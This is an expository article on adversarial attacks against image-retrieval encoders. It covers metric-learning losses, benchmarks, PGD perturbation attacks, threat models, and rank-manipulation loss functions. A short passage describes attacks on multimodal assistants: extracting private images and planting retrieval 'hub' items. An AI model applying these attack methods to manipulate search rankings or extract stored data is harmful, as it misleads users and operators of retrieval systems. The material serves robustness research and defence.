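# Adversarial robustness of deep metric learning and image retrieval

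## How image retrieval works and where it can be attacked

Image retrieval is the task of finding the pictures in a stored collection that are most similar to one a user supplies. Visual search engines and shopping sites depend on it, as do software that checks whether a new graphic design copies a protected one and robots that work out where they are by matching their camera view against geo-tagged photographs. Most current systems match images using an encoder, a neural network that turns an image into a vector called an embedding. Deep metric learning trains encoders so that pictures of the same thing get embeddings that are close together.

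An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image, often too small to see, computed to make a neural network fail. Researchers first studied such changes on classifiers, which assign an image to one of a fixed set of categories. Retrieval has the same weakness, because a perturbation moves the image's embedding and can change which stored images lie nearest. Newer encoders are still vulnerable. In *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models*, Kira, Rasheed and Mazzara (2026) attacked SuperVLAD and BoQ, two current place-recognition models, with changes of at most one level out of 255 to each colour value. Under attack, the top result was correct for at most 0.2% of queries across four benchmarks.

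### One search from start to finish

Suppose a shopper uploads a photo of an armchair to a shop's visual search. The photo is the query. The service shrinks it to a standard size, commonly 224 by 224 pixels, and runs it through the encoder, which returns an embedding of a few hundred numbers or more. *All You Need to Know About Training Image Retrieval Models* (Berton, Musgrave and Masone, 2025) compared tens of thousands of training runs and got the best results with DINOv2, a vision network that learned from unlabelled images. Its base version gives 768 numbers per image, while BoQ gives 12,288. Most systems then scale the embedding to length 1, so every embedding lies on a sphere of radius 1 and no two can be more than 2 apart.

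The shop encodes its own pictures the same way, once and in advance, and keeps the vectors. These pictures make up the gallery, and each is a candidate for the result list. Berton and colleagues put the storage needed at about 400 gigabytes for 100 million images with 1,024 numbers each.

To answer the query $q$, the service computes its distance to each candidate $c$,

$$d(q,c) = \lVert f(q) - f(c) \rVert,$$

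where $f$ is the encoder, and sorts the candidates with the smallest distance first. Some systems use cosine similarity in place of distance. On the unit sphere this makes no difference to the order, since $d^2 = 2 - 2\cos$. The shopper sees the top of the sorted list, usually just the pictures. As Li, Li and colleagues (2021), in *QAIR*, point out, a search engine of this kind returns neither a class label nor a confidence score, which leaves an outside attacker with less to work from than a classifier would give.

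Candidate $a$ ranks above candidate $b$ when $d(q,a) < d(q,b)$. To rank $b$ above $a$, an attacker must reverse this inequality, which may be possible by moving any one of the three embeddings. Perturbing the query affects only one search, but the encoder processes a perturbed gallery image once, when the shop indexes it, and the displaced embedding stays in the index for every later search until someone removes the image or changes the encoder.

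### How the encoder learns distances

The usual training data are pictures with class labels, and a loss function turns the labels into a number for training to make small. The oldest such function in common use, the contrastive loss, works on pairs. In the form that Wu, Manmatha and colleagues (2017), in *Sampling Matters in Deep Embedding Learning*, give, it is

$$L_{\text{contrastive}} = y\,d^2 + (1-y)\,\max(0,\ \alpha - d)^2,$$

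with $y = 1$ for two pictures of the same class and $y = 0$ otherwise. Pictures of one class attract each other without limit. Pictures of different classes repel each other until they are $\alpha$ apart. The drawback is that a single $\alpha$ has to serve every pair of classes, however much some classes vary and others do not.

The triplet loss drops the fixed distance. It takes an anchor $a$, a positive $p$ of the same class and a negative $n$ of another class:

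$$L_{\text{triplet}} = \max\big(0,\ d(a,p) - d(a,n) + m\big).$$

The loss is zero once the negative is farther from the anchor than the positive is, by at least the margin $m$. With $m = 0.2$, a positive at distance 0.7 and a negative at 0.8 are in the right order, but the loss is still 0.1 because the gap is smaller than the margin. If the negative is at 0.6 instead, the order is wrong and the loss is 0.3. The difference $d(a,p) - d(a,n)$ is the triplet's hardness, and the encoder ranks the triplet wrongly when it is above zero. Papers differ in whether they square the distances. *FaceNet* (Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin, 2015), which describes a face-recognition system from Google, uses squared distances with a margin of 0.2, while *Adversarial Attack and Defense in Deep Ranking* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2021) uses plain distances with the same margin. With squared distances, the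 loss in the first example is 0.05 instead of 0.1, so a margin of 0.2 is not equivalent in the two papers.

A triplet shows the encoder one negative at a time. The multi-similarity loss of Wang, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Similarity Loss with General Pair Weighting for Deep Metric Learning*, looks at all the informative pairs that an anchor has in a training batch. It first discards the easy ones: a negative stays if it is more similar to the anchor than the least similar positive, give or take a small tolerance, and a positive stays if it is less similar than the most similar negative. For anchor $i$, with $S_{ik}$ the cosine similarity to picture $k$ and $P_i$ and $N_i$ the surviving positives and negatives, the loss is

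$$L_i = \frac{1}{\alpha}\log\Big(1+\sum_{k\in P_i} e^{-\alpha(S_{ik}-\lambda)}\Big) + \frac{1}{\beta}\log\Big(1+\sum_{k\in N_i} e^{\beta(S_{ik}-\lambda)}\Big).$$

The exponentials set the weights, so with the published setting $\beta = 50$, a negative whose cosine similarity is 0.1 higher than another's counts about 150 times as much. On a benchmark of car photographs, the top result was correct for 67.0% of queries with selection alone, 73.2% with weighting alone, and 77.3% with both. Developers of place-recognition models typically train with this loss.

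Proxy losses avoid comparing pictures with pictures. They learn one extra vector per class, the proxy, that stands in for the whole class during training. The original version, Proxy-NCA, has the loss

$$L(x) = -s(x,p^+) + \log\sum_{p^-} e^{s(x,p^-)},$$

where $s$ is cosine similarity, $p^+$ the proxy of the picture's own class and $p^-$ runs over the others. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Anchor Loss for Deep Metric Learning*, turned the comparison round. Their loss takes each proxy as the anchor and sets it against every picture in the batch, so that a badly placed picture gets a stronger correction than a well placed one. In Proxy-NCA, the pull towards the right proxy has the same strength for all. The attraction of proxies is cost. With $M$ training pictures and $C$ classes there are on the order of $M^3$ triplets but only $M \times C$ picture-proxy pairs. For the largest of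 the three standard benchmarks, that is roughly 200 trillion against 670 million.

The choice of loss matters less for ordinary accuracy than the literature once claimed. In *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020) tuned a range of losses under equal conditions, and most performed about the same. Berton and colleagues found a difference that depends on hardware. Losses that learn a vector per class do well even with small batches, but losses that compare images directly overtake them at batch sizes of around 256 to 512.

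Triplet training depends a good deal on which triplets it uses. Picking negatives at random wastes most of the effort, and Wu and colleagues give a geometric explanation. Points spread evenly over a unit sphere in many dimensions are nearly all the same distance apart, about $\sqrt{2}$, or 1.41. In 128 dimensions, the typical deviation from that distance is only about 0.06. So with a margin of 0.2, a random negative stops producing any loss once the positive is within about 1.2 of the anchor, which is a loose requirement when the largest possible distance is 2.

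Picking the hardest negatives can cause model collapse, in which the encoder gives nearly the same vector for every image. The correction to a negative points along the line between its embedding and the anchor's, so when the two nearly coincide, noise decides the direction. With squared distances, the push on a negative also weakens as it comes closer, while the pull on a distant positive stays strong, so the embeddings gather at a single point. Schroff and colleagues avoided collapse by using semi-hard negatives, which are farther from the anchor than the positive but still inside the margin. To find enough of them, they needed batches of around 1,800 faces, with about 40 of each person. Wu and colleagues objected that semi-hard negatives become scarce as training goes on. They instead drew negatives evenly across the range of distances and capped how often the very close ones appear. A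 defence that trains on attacked images also risks collapse, because it deliberately feeds the encoder unusually hard examples.

Researchers normally test an encoder on classes it never saw in training. Song, Xiang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Metric Learning via Lifted Structured Feature Embedding*, split their data this way because they wanted the network to learn a general notion of similarity rather than a list of categories. Working services also need encoders that handle new classes, because a shop adds products every week and doesn't retrain the encoder for each one. Any defence must work on new classes too, since resistance to attack learned on one set of bird species is of little use unless it carries over to other species.

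### Scores and benchmarks

The most common score is recall at 1, or R@1, the percentage of queries whose top result belongs to the same class as the query. Recall at K counts a query as a success if any of the K nearest candidates belongs to that class. In most benchmarks, each test image serves as the query once, and the remaining test images form the gallery. Attacked R@1 is R@1 measured after an attacker has perturbed the queries.

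R@1 says nothing about the rest of the list. Mean average precision does. For one query, take each position that holds a correct picture, note what share of the results down to that position is correct, and average those shares over all the correct pictures in the gallery; then average over queries. Musgrave and colleagues recommend a version, MAP@R, that stops after the first $R$ results, where $R$ is the number of gallery pictures in the query's class:

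$$\text{MAP@}R = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{i=1}^{R} P(i),$$

with $P(i)$ the precision down to position $i$ if the result there is correct, and zero if it is not. Say $R = 3$ and the results run right, wrong, right. The score is (1 + 0 + 2/3) / 3, or 56%, and R@1 counts the query as a full success. If the results run wrong, right, right, MAP@R is 39% and R@1 counts a failure. A list of ten in which only the first is right, when all ten could have been, gets 100 on R@1 and 10 on MAP@R. For someone judging an attack this cuts both ways. An attack can ruin everything below the top result without touching R@1, and it can bring R@1 to zero while the right picture sits in second place.

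Three datasets recur throughout the literature, and *CouCE* (2026), a recent proposal for training encoders, still treats them as the standard set:

- CUB-200-2011, or CUB: 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species.
- Cars-196, or CARS: 16,185 photographs of 196 car models.
- Stanford Online Products, or SOP: 120,053 photographs from eBay listings of 22,634 products.

The first half of the classes is used for training and the second half for testing. *Combined Hyperbolic and Euclidean Soft Triple Loss* (2025) reports an average of 58.9 images per class for CUB, 82.6 for CARS and 5.3 for SOP. An SOP query has only a handful of correct matches among about 60,000 test images, so SOP is the closest of the three to a real shop, though still a small one.

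Scores on these datasets depend heavily on which pretrained network a method starts from. Musgrave and colleagues tested networks trained only on ImageNet, a general collection of labelled photographs, without any metric learning. On CUB, GoogLeNet reached an R@1 of 41.1 and BN-Inception 51.1. Berton and colleagues found that DINOv2 does about as well on CUB without further training as with it. A ten-point difference between two defences therefore means little if they started from different networks.

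### Perturbation budgets, PGD and access

Tests limit how much an attacker can change an image, since an attacker with no limit could simply replace it. The limit, called the perturbation budget, is usually the largest change allowed to each red, green or blue value of each pixel. These values range from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets each one rise or fall by at most eight levels. In symbols, $\lVert r \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon$, where $r$ is the perturbation and $\varepsilon$ is the budget. Zhou and colleagues used 2/255 and 8/255 on photographs, and as much as 77/255 on simple greyscale images of digits and clothes. A few papers instead limit the Euclidean size of the whole perturbation. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Deep Metric Learning* (Panum, Wang and colleagues, 2021) reports results for a per-value budget of 0.01, about 2.5 levels, and for a Euclidean budget of 4.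 These two budgets are close in Euclidean terms, because changing all 150,528 values of a 224-by-224 colour image by 0.01 gives a perturbation of Euclidean size 3.9.

Budgets from different papers are comparable only in the same units. Software usually divides pixel values by the standard deviation of each colour channel, around 0.23, before passing them to the encoder, and some attack code applies the budget after this rescaling. A budget of 0.01 in rescaled units is less than a quarter as large as 0.01 in pixel units. Kira and colleagues work in rescaled units and convert their budgets back to pixel units before reporting them, but not every paper does.

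The standard way to spend a budget is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which retrieval researchers take from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). It needs a loss that becomes smaller as the attacker gets closer to the goal. PGD computes how that loss responds to each pixel value, moves every value a small step $\alpha$ in the helpful direction, then clips the image back into the budget and into the range of valid colours:

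$$x_{t+1} = \text{Clip}\big(x_t - \alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla L(x_t))\big).$$

The attack then repeats this step. Panum and colleagues used five steps of size $2\varepsilon/5$, so that a value could move from one edge of the budget to the other if the gradient kept the same direction. With a per-value budget of 0.01, the R@1 of an ordinary encoder trained with the triplet loss fell from 59.3 to 4.0 on CUB and from 69.6 to 0.2 on SOP. Those networks date from 2021, but the 2026 figures for place recognition suggest that stronger encoders are no more robust to such attacks.

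Computing the gradient for PGD requires the encoder's weights. An attacker who has them has white-box access, and one who doesn't has black-box access. Li and colleagues distinguish two ways to attack with black-box access. The attacker can build a substitute encoder and perturb an image to fool it, hoping that the image also fools the real encoder. Or the attacker can send many slightly different images to the real service and estimate the gradient from changes in the result lists.

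Few attackers of a live service have its weights, but robustness tests usually start with white-box attacks, which assume full access to the model. Zhou and colleagues argue that a model that withstands a simple white-box attack will probably withstand less direct attacks too. This holds as long as the white-box attack was well designed, because a defence can make PGD fail by disrupting the gradients it follows, without making the encoder any harder to fool.

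### Choosing a threat model

A threat model specifies which images the attacker can change, what the attacker wants and what the attacker knows. Without one, researchers cannot test the claim that a system is robust.

An attacker may be able to alter the query, a gallery image or part of the training data. Attacks on training data are the least familiar of these in retrieval. Berton and colleagues randomly relabelled up to 32% of the training images in CUB and CARS and saw little effect on accuracy. Such results do not cover deliberate attacks, because random errors tend to cancel out and an attacker would choose ones that don't.

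An attacker's easiest goal is to put any wrong result at the top. Harder goals are to retrieve a particular image, raise or lower a chosen item's rank across many searches, or reorder the top results. The attacker may also want the rest of the list to look normal, since irrelevant results, such as toasters in a search for a lamp, can arouse suspicion. Each goal needs its own loss function for PGD to optimize.

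An attacker may know the model's weights and the stored gallery vectors, a sample of typical queries, or nothing beyond the result list. Multimodal assistants, which are chatbots that look up stored images and documents to write an answer, can reveal even less, because the user sees the answer but not the search results. The attacker in *Walking the Embedding Space* (2026) has only this access and submits a series of images to make an assistant reproduce pictures from its private store. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (2026) deals with an attacker who can write to such a store and plants an item designed to turn up in many unrelated searches.

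| Setting | What the attacker can change | Aim | What the attacker knows | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product search: a seller | Listing pictures in the gallery | Raise the seller's own product, or lower a competitor's | Encoder weights | Zhou and colleagues |
| Product search: a go-between who intercepts uploads | The shopper's query | Promote or bury chosen products | Encoder weights | Zhou and colleagues |
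| Copy detection | The copied design, submitted as a query | Keep the original out of the top results | The returned list | Li and colleagues |
| Place recognition | The camera image; the gallery is read-only | Any wrong place on top | Encoder weights and gallery embeddings | Kira and colleagues |
| Person re-identification (finding one person across cameras) | The attacker's own appearance | Avoid a match, or match a chosen other person | Varies; white-box attacks stand in for both aims in tests | Zhou and colleagues |
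| Multimodal assistant: a contributor | Items in the store, but not the queries | Appear in many unrelated searches | The encoder and a sample of typical queries | *Adversarial Hubness Detector* |
| Multimodal assistant: an outside user | The query image | Extract stored pictures | The assistant's answers | *Walking the Embedding Space* |

Some of these entries are more plausible than others. Sellers control the pictures in their own listings, but to push a competitor's product down the search results this way, they would have to alter a picture in the competitor's listing, which requires a break-in or lax controls at the marketplace. An ordinary seller also would not have the model's weights unless the shop uses a public encoder such as DINOv2 without further training.

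A good result in one row also does not carry over to the next. Kira and colleagues do not test attacks on the gallery, reasoning that the operator builds the map in advance and then locks it. That is reasonable for a robot's map but would not be for a marketplace, where strangers upload the gallery images.

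## Why metric-learning losses leave embeddings easy to move

For a triplet whose loss is zero, the margin determines how large an embedding shift the ranking is certain to survive. Suppose an attacker's perturbation moves the query's embedding by a distance $s$, the embedding shift. By the triangle inequality, the query's distance to the positive grows by at most $s$ and its distance to the negative shrinks by at most $s$, so the gap between the two distances shrinks by at most $2s$. A margin of 0.2 therefore guarantees the order only for shifts below 0.1. *RetrievalGuard* (Wu, Zhang and Huang, 2022) proves the general rule for R@1, that the top result keeps the right class while the shift is less than half the difference between the query's distances to the nearest wrong candidate and the nearest right one.

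The limit depends on which images the attacker controls. Moving a single gallery image changes only one of the two distances, so the limit doubles to 0.2. Moving all three images by up to $s$ each can shrink the gap by $4s$, so the limit falls to 0.05. *Towards Adversarially Robust Deep Metric Learning* (Ke, 2025) raises this problem for systems that cluster unlabelled images, where the attacker may control both images in a comparison.

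An example on the unit circle shows how small a shift can change the ranking. Put the query at 0 degrees, the positive at −20 and the negative at +40. The straight-line distance between points an angle $\theta$ apart is $2\sin(\theta/2)$, so the positive is at distance 0.347 from the query and the negative at 0.684. The gap of 0.337 exceeds the margin, so the loss is zero and this triplet no longer affects training. But the query becomes closer to the negative once it moves past +10 degrees, the midpoint between the two candidates. That takes a shift of just over $2\sin 5°$, or 0.174. The half-gap rule guarantees that the ranking holds for shifts up to 0.168, which is close to the actual limit.

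Embeddings from real encoders move much farther than that. Zhou and Patel (2022), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness for Deep Metric Learning*, trained a ResNet-18 on CUB with a margin of 0.2 and no defence. They pushed each embedding as far from its starting point as a perturbation budget of 8/255 allowed. The mean shift was 1.76, about ten times what the circle example requires. It was 1.82 on CARS and 1.69 on SOP. Random points on the sphere are typically 1.41 apart, so on average a perturbed image's embedding ends up farther from its original position than a random point would be.

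A larger margin cannot compensate for embeddings that move easily. In the most favourable triplet, the positive coincides with the query and the negative lies on the opposite side of the unit sphere. Even then, shifting the query by 1.41 towards the negative leaves it equally far from both. A robust encoder must therefore limit how far embeddings move when the input is perturbed. Researchers have offered several explanations of why ordinary training does not produce such an encoder.

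### The loss ignores the slope around each image

The triplet loss depends on the embeddings of the training images and on nothing else. Two encoders that agree on every training image have the same loss, even if one is almost flat around each image and the other is very steep. The usual measure of steepness is the Lipschitz constant $L$, the largest ratio between a change in the embedding and the change in the image that causes it. If the gap is $g$, no perturbation of Euclidean size below

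$$\frac{g}{2L}$$

can reverse the order. Training raises $g$ to the margin and puts no limit on $L$.

A perturbation that changes every value of a 224-by-224 colour image by the full budget of 8/255 has a Euclidean size of 12.2. Keeping the resulting shift in the embedding below 0.1 requires the encoder's slope to be no more than about 0.008, whereas a shift of 1.76 from the same perturbation implies a slope of at least 0.14.

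Mathematically, the loss does not constrain the slope, but it is less certain how much the slope explains differences between trained encoders. Panum and colleagues suggest, as an intuition, that training on perturbed images lowers the Lipschitz constant. To illustrate this, they used an encoder to map artificial data onto a circle. The data consisted of two classes of random points, each point with as many values as a photograph. Embeddings shifted much less under attack after training on perturbed points than after ordinary training. Zhou and Patel measured a similar effect on photographs, where training on perturbed triplets reduced the mean shift on CUB from 1.76 to about 0.5.

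However, the shift has to be compared with the gap between right and wrong candidates, because a small shift alone doesn't prove robustness. In one of Zhou and Patel's failed runs, the mean shift was 0.000 but R@1 was only 0.8, because the encoder had collapsed and left no such gap.

Classifiers trained without a metric loss can also have embeddings that are easy to move. Their standard loss, cross-entropy, penalises a low predicted probability for the correct class, and it too depends only on the network's outputs at the training images. Zhong and Deng (2019), in *Adversarial Learning with Margin-based Triplet Embedding Regularization*, describe an attack on networks trained with cross-entropy. The attack treats the layer just before the class scores as an embedding and perturbs an image until its embedding closely matches that of a chosen image from another class.

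Including perturbed images in the loss does help. In *Metric Learning for Adversarial Robustness*, Mao, Zhong and colleagues (2019) added a triplet loss to a classifier's training, with at least one perturbed image in every triplet. The loss pulls clean and perturbed images of the same class together and pushes other classes away. Panum and colleagues cite this work as evidence that metric losses can make classifiers more robust. This finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that the triplet form itself makes embeddings easy to move.

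### Satisfied triplets teach nothing

Unlike cross-entropy, the triplet loss gives no gradient for a triplet that already meets the margin, so that triplet no longer influences the encoder. Zhou and colleagues point out that a perturbation can turn such an easy triplet into one with a large loss. Ordinary training will not correct the steep region that makes this possible, because it only evaluates the unperturbed images.

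Many triplets start out with a loss close to zero. Zhou and Patel measured the hardness of CUB triplets with a ResNet-18 that started from ImageNet weights, and randomly picked triplets had a mean hardness of −0.164. With a margin of 0.2, a triplet at that hardness has a loss of only 0.036, so training can correct it only slightly before the gradient disappears.

If missing gradients were the main cause, encoders that keep receiving unsatisfied triplets should resist attack better. Zhou and Patel's results test this, although they ran the experiment for another purpose. They trained five undefended encoders on CUB, each with a different way of picking triplets, and scored them with the Empirical Robustness Score (ERS), an average of normalised results under a fixed set of white-box attacks, where higher is better. Random triplets gave an ERS of 3.8. Always taking the hardest negative in the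 batch gave 5.0, even though those triplets had a mean hardness of +0.044 and so a loss well above zero. The best of the five methods reached 6.2, while training on perturbed triplets reached about 36.

The choice of triplets changes the score by two or three points, whereas a defence raises it by thirty. Attacks at 8/255 push most individual results to zero for all undefended encoders, so the scores are not very sensitive here, and a weaker attack might reveal a larger benefit from hard triplets. Still, the vanishing gradient looks like a minor contributor at most. The contrastive loss keeps pulling images of one class together at any distance, yet encoders trained with it fail just as badly, which is further evidence against the vanishing-gradient explanation.

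### There is no fixed target

In classification, the loss for an image depends on that image, its label and the network. In metric learning, it also depends on the other images in the comparison, which Panum and colleagues regard as the main difference between the two settings. In Ke's description of the difference, a classifier's target is a fixed vector with a one in the correct category's position, whereas the nearest equivalent in metric learning is the class centre in embedding space, which keeps moving until training ends.

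The loss for each picture depends on other pictures by definition. The direct way to train against the worst case is therefore to perturb the entire training set at once, so that each picture is attacked in the presence of all the other attacked pictures. Panum and colleagues reject this as unworkable because standard training methods process small batches. Instead, they perturb only the positive in each pair or triplet, since perturbed negatives can come too close to the anchor and make training unstable. Ke conjectures that moving targets also make it hard for adapted defences to converge.

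The lack of a fixed target matters chiefly as an obstacle to adversarial training. It does not explain why an undefended encoder is weak, because small perturbations also fool ordinary classifiers, which have fixed targets. Proxy losses allow a partial test within metric learning, since they give each class its own target vector, although these proxies are learned along with the encoder and so move during training. Ke trained encoders on CUB with the Proxy Anchor loss. The encoders separated the classes clearly on clean images but poorly under attack, even with defences borrowed from classification. If a target for each class were enough to keep embeddings in place, we would expect some sign of it in these results.

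### Spreading images over the sphere

Self-supervised contrastive training works without labels. It creates a positive by cropping or recolouring the anchor and treats every other picture in the batch as a negative. Some of those negatives belong to the anchor's own class, and the loss pushes them away regardless. Gupta, Akhtar and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning Leads to Higher Adversarial Susceptibility*, argue that these false negatives make encoders easier to attack. The argument has three steps:

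1. Because all pictures repel one another, they end up spread evenly over the sphere.
2. An even spread of pictures leaves classes wide and close to their neighbours.
3. A picture close to another class needs only a small push to cross over.

The first step has been proved only in the limit of very large batches. For the second, Gupta and colleagues give a rough geometric argument and a measurement. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, the average distance between classes was 1.19 times the average distance within a class for the self-supervised encoder, and 1.98 times for an encoder trained with a contrastive loss and labels. They describe the third step as intuitive, but it depends on an assumption, because two encoders with the same class separation can have very different slopes.

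The experiments compare three kinds of training on the same network, ResNet-50, with nearly the same image augmentation. The attack is AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks on classifiers, with a budget of 1/255. The figures are percentages of images classified correctly.

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy with labels | 95.4 | 18.6 | 74.9 | 13.6 |
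| Contrastive with labels | 95.5 | 24.3 | 76.3 | 11.9 |
| Contrastive without labels | 92.7 | 13.7 | 68.9 | 8.7 |

The self-supervised encoder does worst on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The contrastive loss with labels does better than cross-entropy on CIFAR-10 but worse on CIFAR-100, so comparing images with one another does not seem harmful in itself.

Two further results support this explanation. SwAV, a self-supervised method without a contrastive loss, also forces pictures to spread evenly, and on ImageNet it was about as weak as SimCLR, a standard contrastive method. Gupta and colleagues detected and removed likely false negatives during training, which raised accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 from 13.7% to 19.3% without training on perturbed images. This closed about half of the gap to the encoder trained with labels.

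Spreading embeddings evenly makes a difference only under small perturbation budgets, since at 8/255 PGD reduced the accuracy of both the supervised and the self-supervised models to 0.0. The experiments also measure classification, and retrieval may behave differently. Most importantly, the triplet and contrastive losses used in retrieval rely on labels, so they do not push pictures of the same class apart. The explanation therefore applies mainly to retrieval systems that use a self-supervised encoder unchanged. Even for those, much depends on the training method. DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, uses no negatives, and under PGD at 0.25/255 it classified 58.0% of ImageNet pictures correctly, against 59.6% for a supervised network of the same design. At 1/255, the figures were 14.1% and 27.5%.

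### High intrinsic dimension

The distance an embedding must move to change the ranking also matters, and it depends on how crowded the neighbourhood is. The local intrinsic dimension $\ell$ measures this crowding by how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance from the query. Doubling a small radius multiplies the number of neighbours inside it by about $2^\ell$. When $\ell$ is high, most neighbours lie at nearly the same distance from the query, so a slight movement changes their order.

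Amsaleg, Bailey and colleagues (2020), in *High Intrinsic Dimensionality Facilitates Adversarial Attack*, derived how much movement an attacker needs. To bring a candidate from rank $k_x$ to rank $k_t$, it has to cover a fraction of its distance to the query of about

$$\delta \approx 1-\left(\frac{k_t}{k_x}\right)^{1/\ell}.$$

To move from rank 100 into the top 10, as a seller might want, a candidate has to cover 37% of its distance to the query when $\ell = 5$, but only 7% when $\ell = 30$. The analysis also applies to moving the query and to pushing an image down the ranking.

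Amsaleg and colleagues had stated that an attacker who exceeds this fraction even slightly is certain to succeed. Furon (2020), who co-wrote that work, corrected the claim in *An alternative proof of the vulnerability of retrieval in high intrinsic dimensionality neighborhood*. He derived the full probability distribution of $\delta$ for very large galleries and showed that the formula gives a typical value. This value still depends on $\ell$, and in the example, moving by exactly that fraction succeeds slightly less than half the time.

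Furon checked the distribution on six datasets, four of which contain a billion vectors each, and it fit closely. ResNet-50 embeddings of ImageNet and CIFAR pictures often had $\ell$ above 30, while a billion GoogLeNet embeddings of web pictures often had $\ell$ below 5. The number of coordinates is a poor predictor of $\ell$. The fit was poor for some attempts to reach rank 1 in the web collections, where the necessary movement was larger than predicted. Furon suspects that near-copies of the query are the cause, because an impostor has to get closer to the query than a copy that may already be very close to it.

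The theory does not model changes to pixels. Furon calculated the required movements from the distances between stored vectors, without perturbing any images, and notes that there may be no image whose embedding lies at the desired point. A complete account has to combine the movement an attacker needs with the movement the encoder's slope allows. For an undefended encoder at 8/255, the slope matters more. Even with $\ell = 5$ and the largest possible distance of 2, the candidate in the example needs to move by only 0.74, while the measured mean shifts are above 1.6. Intrinsic dimension should matter more once a defence prevents large shifts.

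The result applies to any nearest-neighbour search over vectors, whatever loss produced them. Other theories link dimension to the vulnerability of classifiers. The survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) describes work on spheres in more than 100 dimensions, where data points are closer on average to an adversarial example than to one another. *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* proves that, for two-layer networks, vulnerability grows when images have many more pixel values than independent ways of varying. A low intrinsic dimension therefore increases vulnerability. This seems to contradict Amsaleg and colleagues, but their proof concerns the neighbourhood in which the search takes place, not the space of input images. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues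 (2026) observe that researchers rarely test the assumptions behind such theories. Furon's comparison with real distances is one exception.

### Comparing losses under the same attack

If robustness depended mainly on the choice of metric loss, encoders that differ only in their loss should perform differently under attack. Panum and colleagues ran their PGD attack, which can change each pixel value by at most 0.01, on ResNet-50 encoders trained with the contrastive and triplet losses. Besides the usual benchmarks, they used VisualPhish, a collection of screenshots of genuine websites and of phishing pages that imitate them. The table gives R@1 with the contrastive loss first and the triplet loss second.

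| Dataset | Clean | Attacked | Attacked, after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 59.1 / 59.3 | 3.9 / 4.0 | 20.3 / 16.9 |
| CARS | 74.0 / 74.0 | 1.4 / 0.7 | 35.7 / 36.2 |
| SOP | 71.8 / 69.6 | 0.7 / 0.2 | 53.6 / 39.3 |
| VisualPhish | 78.2 / 81.9 | 35.7 / 20.8 | 56.7 / 54.7 |

Under attack, the undefended encoders do almost equally badly on the three standard benchmarks, but on VisualPhish the contrastive loss has a 15-point advantage. VisualPhish's test set has only 717 screenshots, but it is the only one on which the attack leaves undefended encoders with enough correct answers for a difference to show. Similar scores of 1 or 2% are weak evidence that two losses are equally robust, and smaller attack budgets would give a fairer comparison.

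There is less evidence on other losses. Musgrave and colleagues found that the triplet loss, the contrastive loss, Proxy-NCA and ArcFace (a classifier-like loss from face recognition) had clean scores between 72.7 and 76.2 on one benchmark. Their study was about clean accuracy, though encoders this closely matched would suit a comparison under attack. Most robust-training work for ranking has also used small networks. Kira and colleagues note that the main defences were developed on ResNet-18 or smaller.

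*Beyond Decision Boundaries* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless claims that embedding systems are vulnerable in a fundamentally different way from classifiers. Its attack trains a network to produce perturbations that push matching pairs apart and pull non-matching pairs together. Training needs white-box access, but the trained network then generates each perturbation in a single pass. Against MarkMatch, which checks whether two ballot marks were made by the same person, the attack cut accuracy from 95.4% to 38.6% and made non-matching pairs look more alike than matching ones.

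This attack is serious, but it does not show that metric models differ in kind from classifiers. MarkMatch gives a yes-or-no answer by comparing a similarity score with a threshold, which is a decision boundary for pairs. To show that metric learning causes a special weakness, researchers would have to train a classifier and a metric model on the same data with the same network, then attack both within the same budget. Gupta and colleagues came closest to that design in their CIFAR experiments, and they found no consistent disadvantage for the contrastive loss when it had labels.

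On SOP, the choice of loss mattered more after adversarial training. Without it, the contrastive and triplet encoders were within a point of each other in R@1 under attack. With it, the contrastive encoder scored 53.6 and the triplet encoder 39.3. On CARS, the two stayed level. Developers who plan to use adversarial training therefore have reason to compare losses after that training, on data like their system's own.

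## Testing with full access to the model

A white-box test runs PGD with access to the encoder's weights and a loss chosen to match the attacker's aim. The choice of loss strongly affects the measured robustness. At a budget of 8/255, the same undefended encoder for bird photographs has an R@1 of 14.1 under one published attack and 0.0 under two others.

### Turning ranks into a loss

Suppose a seller wants a listing picture $c$ to come first for every query in a set $Q$, and can add a perturbation $r$ to it. The aim is to minimise the sum of its ranks,

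$$\sum_{q\in Q} \text{Rank}(q,\ c+r).$$

PGD cannot optimize this sum because the gradient of a rank is zero almost everywhere. A rank is a whole number that changes only when the picture moves past another in the ranking.

Zhou and colleagues replace the rank with inequalities between distances. Write $\tilde c$ for the perturbed picture. It comes first for query $q$ if $d(q,\tilde c) < d(q,x)$ for every other picture $x$ in the gallery $X$, and its rank is one plus the number of these inequalities that fail. Their candidate attack adds up the sizes of the failures instead of counting them:

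$$L_{\text{CA+}} = \sum_{q\in Q}\sum_{x\in X}\max\big(0,\ d(q,\tilde c)-d(q,x)\big).$$

Suppose the seller's picture is at distance 1.2 from the query and three other pictures are at 0.5, 0.9 and 1.3. It ranks third, and the loss is 0.7 + 0.3 + 0 = 1.0. If PGD moves the seller's picture to distance 1.0, it still ranks third, but the loss falls to 0.6. PGD can therefore make progress before the rank changes. To push a competitor's picture down, the attacker reverses the signs inside the brackets.

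With a single query, the seller can change only the distance $d(q,\tilde c)$, so the gradient of the loss is the gradient of that distance multiplied by the number of pictures still ahead. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so it takes the same steps as if it minimised the distance directly. The double sum matters when there are several queries, because it gives more weight to those where more pictures are still ahead of the seller's.

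In the query attack, the attacker perturbs the query instead, to promote or bury a set of chosen candidates $C$. The loss for promoting them is

$$L_{\text{QA+}} = \sum_{c\in C}\sum_{x\in X}\max\big(0,\ d(\tilde q,c)-d(\tilde q,x)\big).$$

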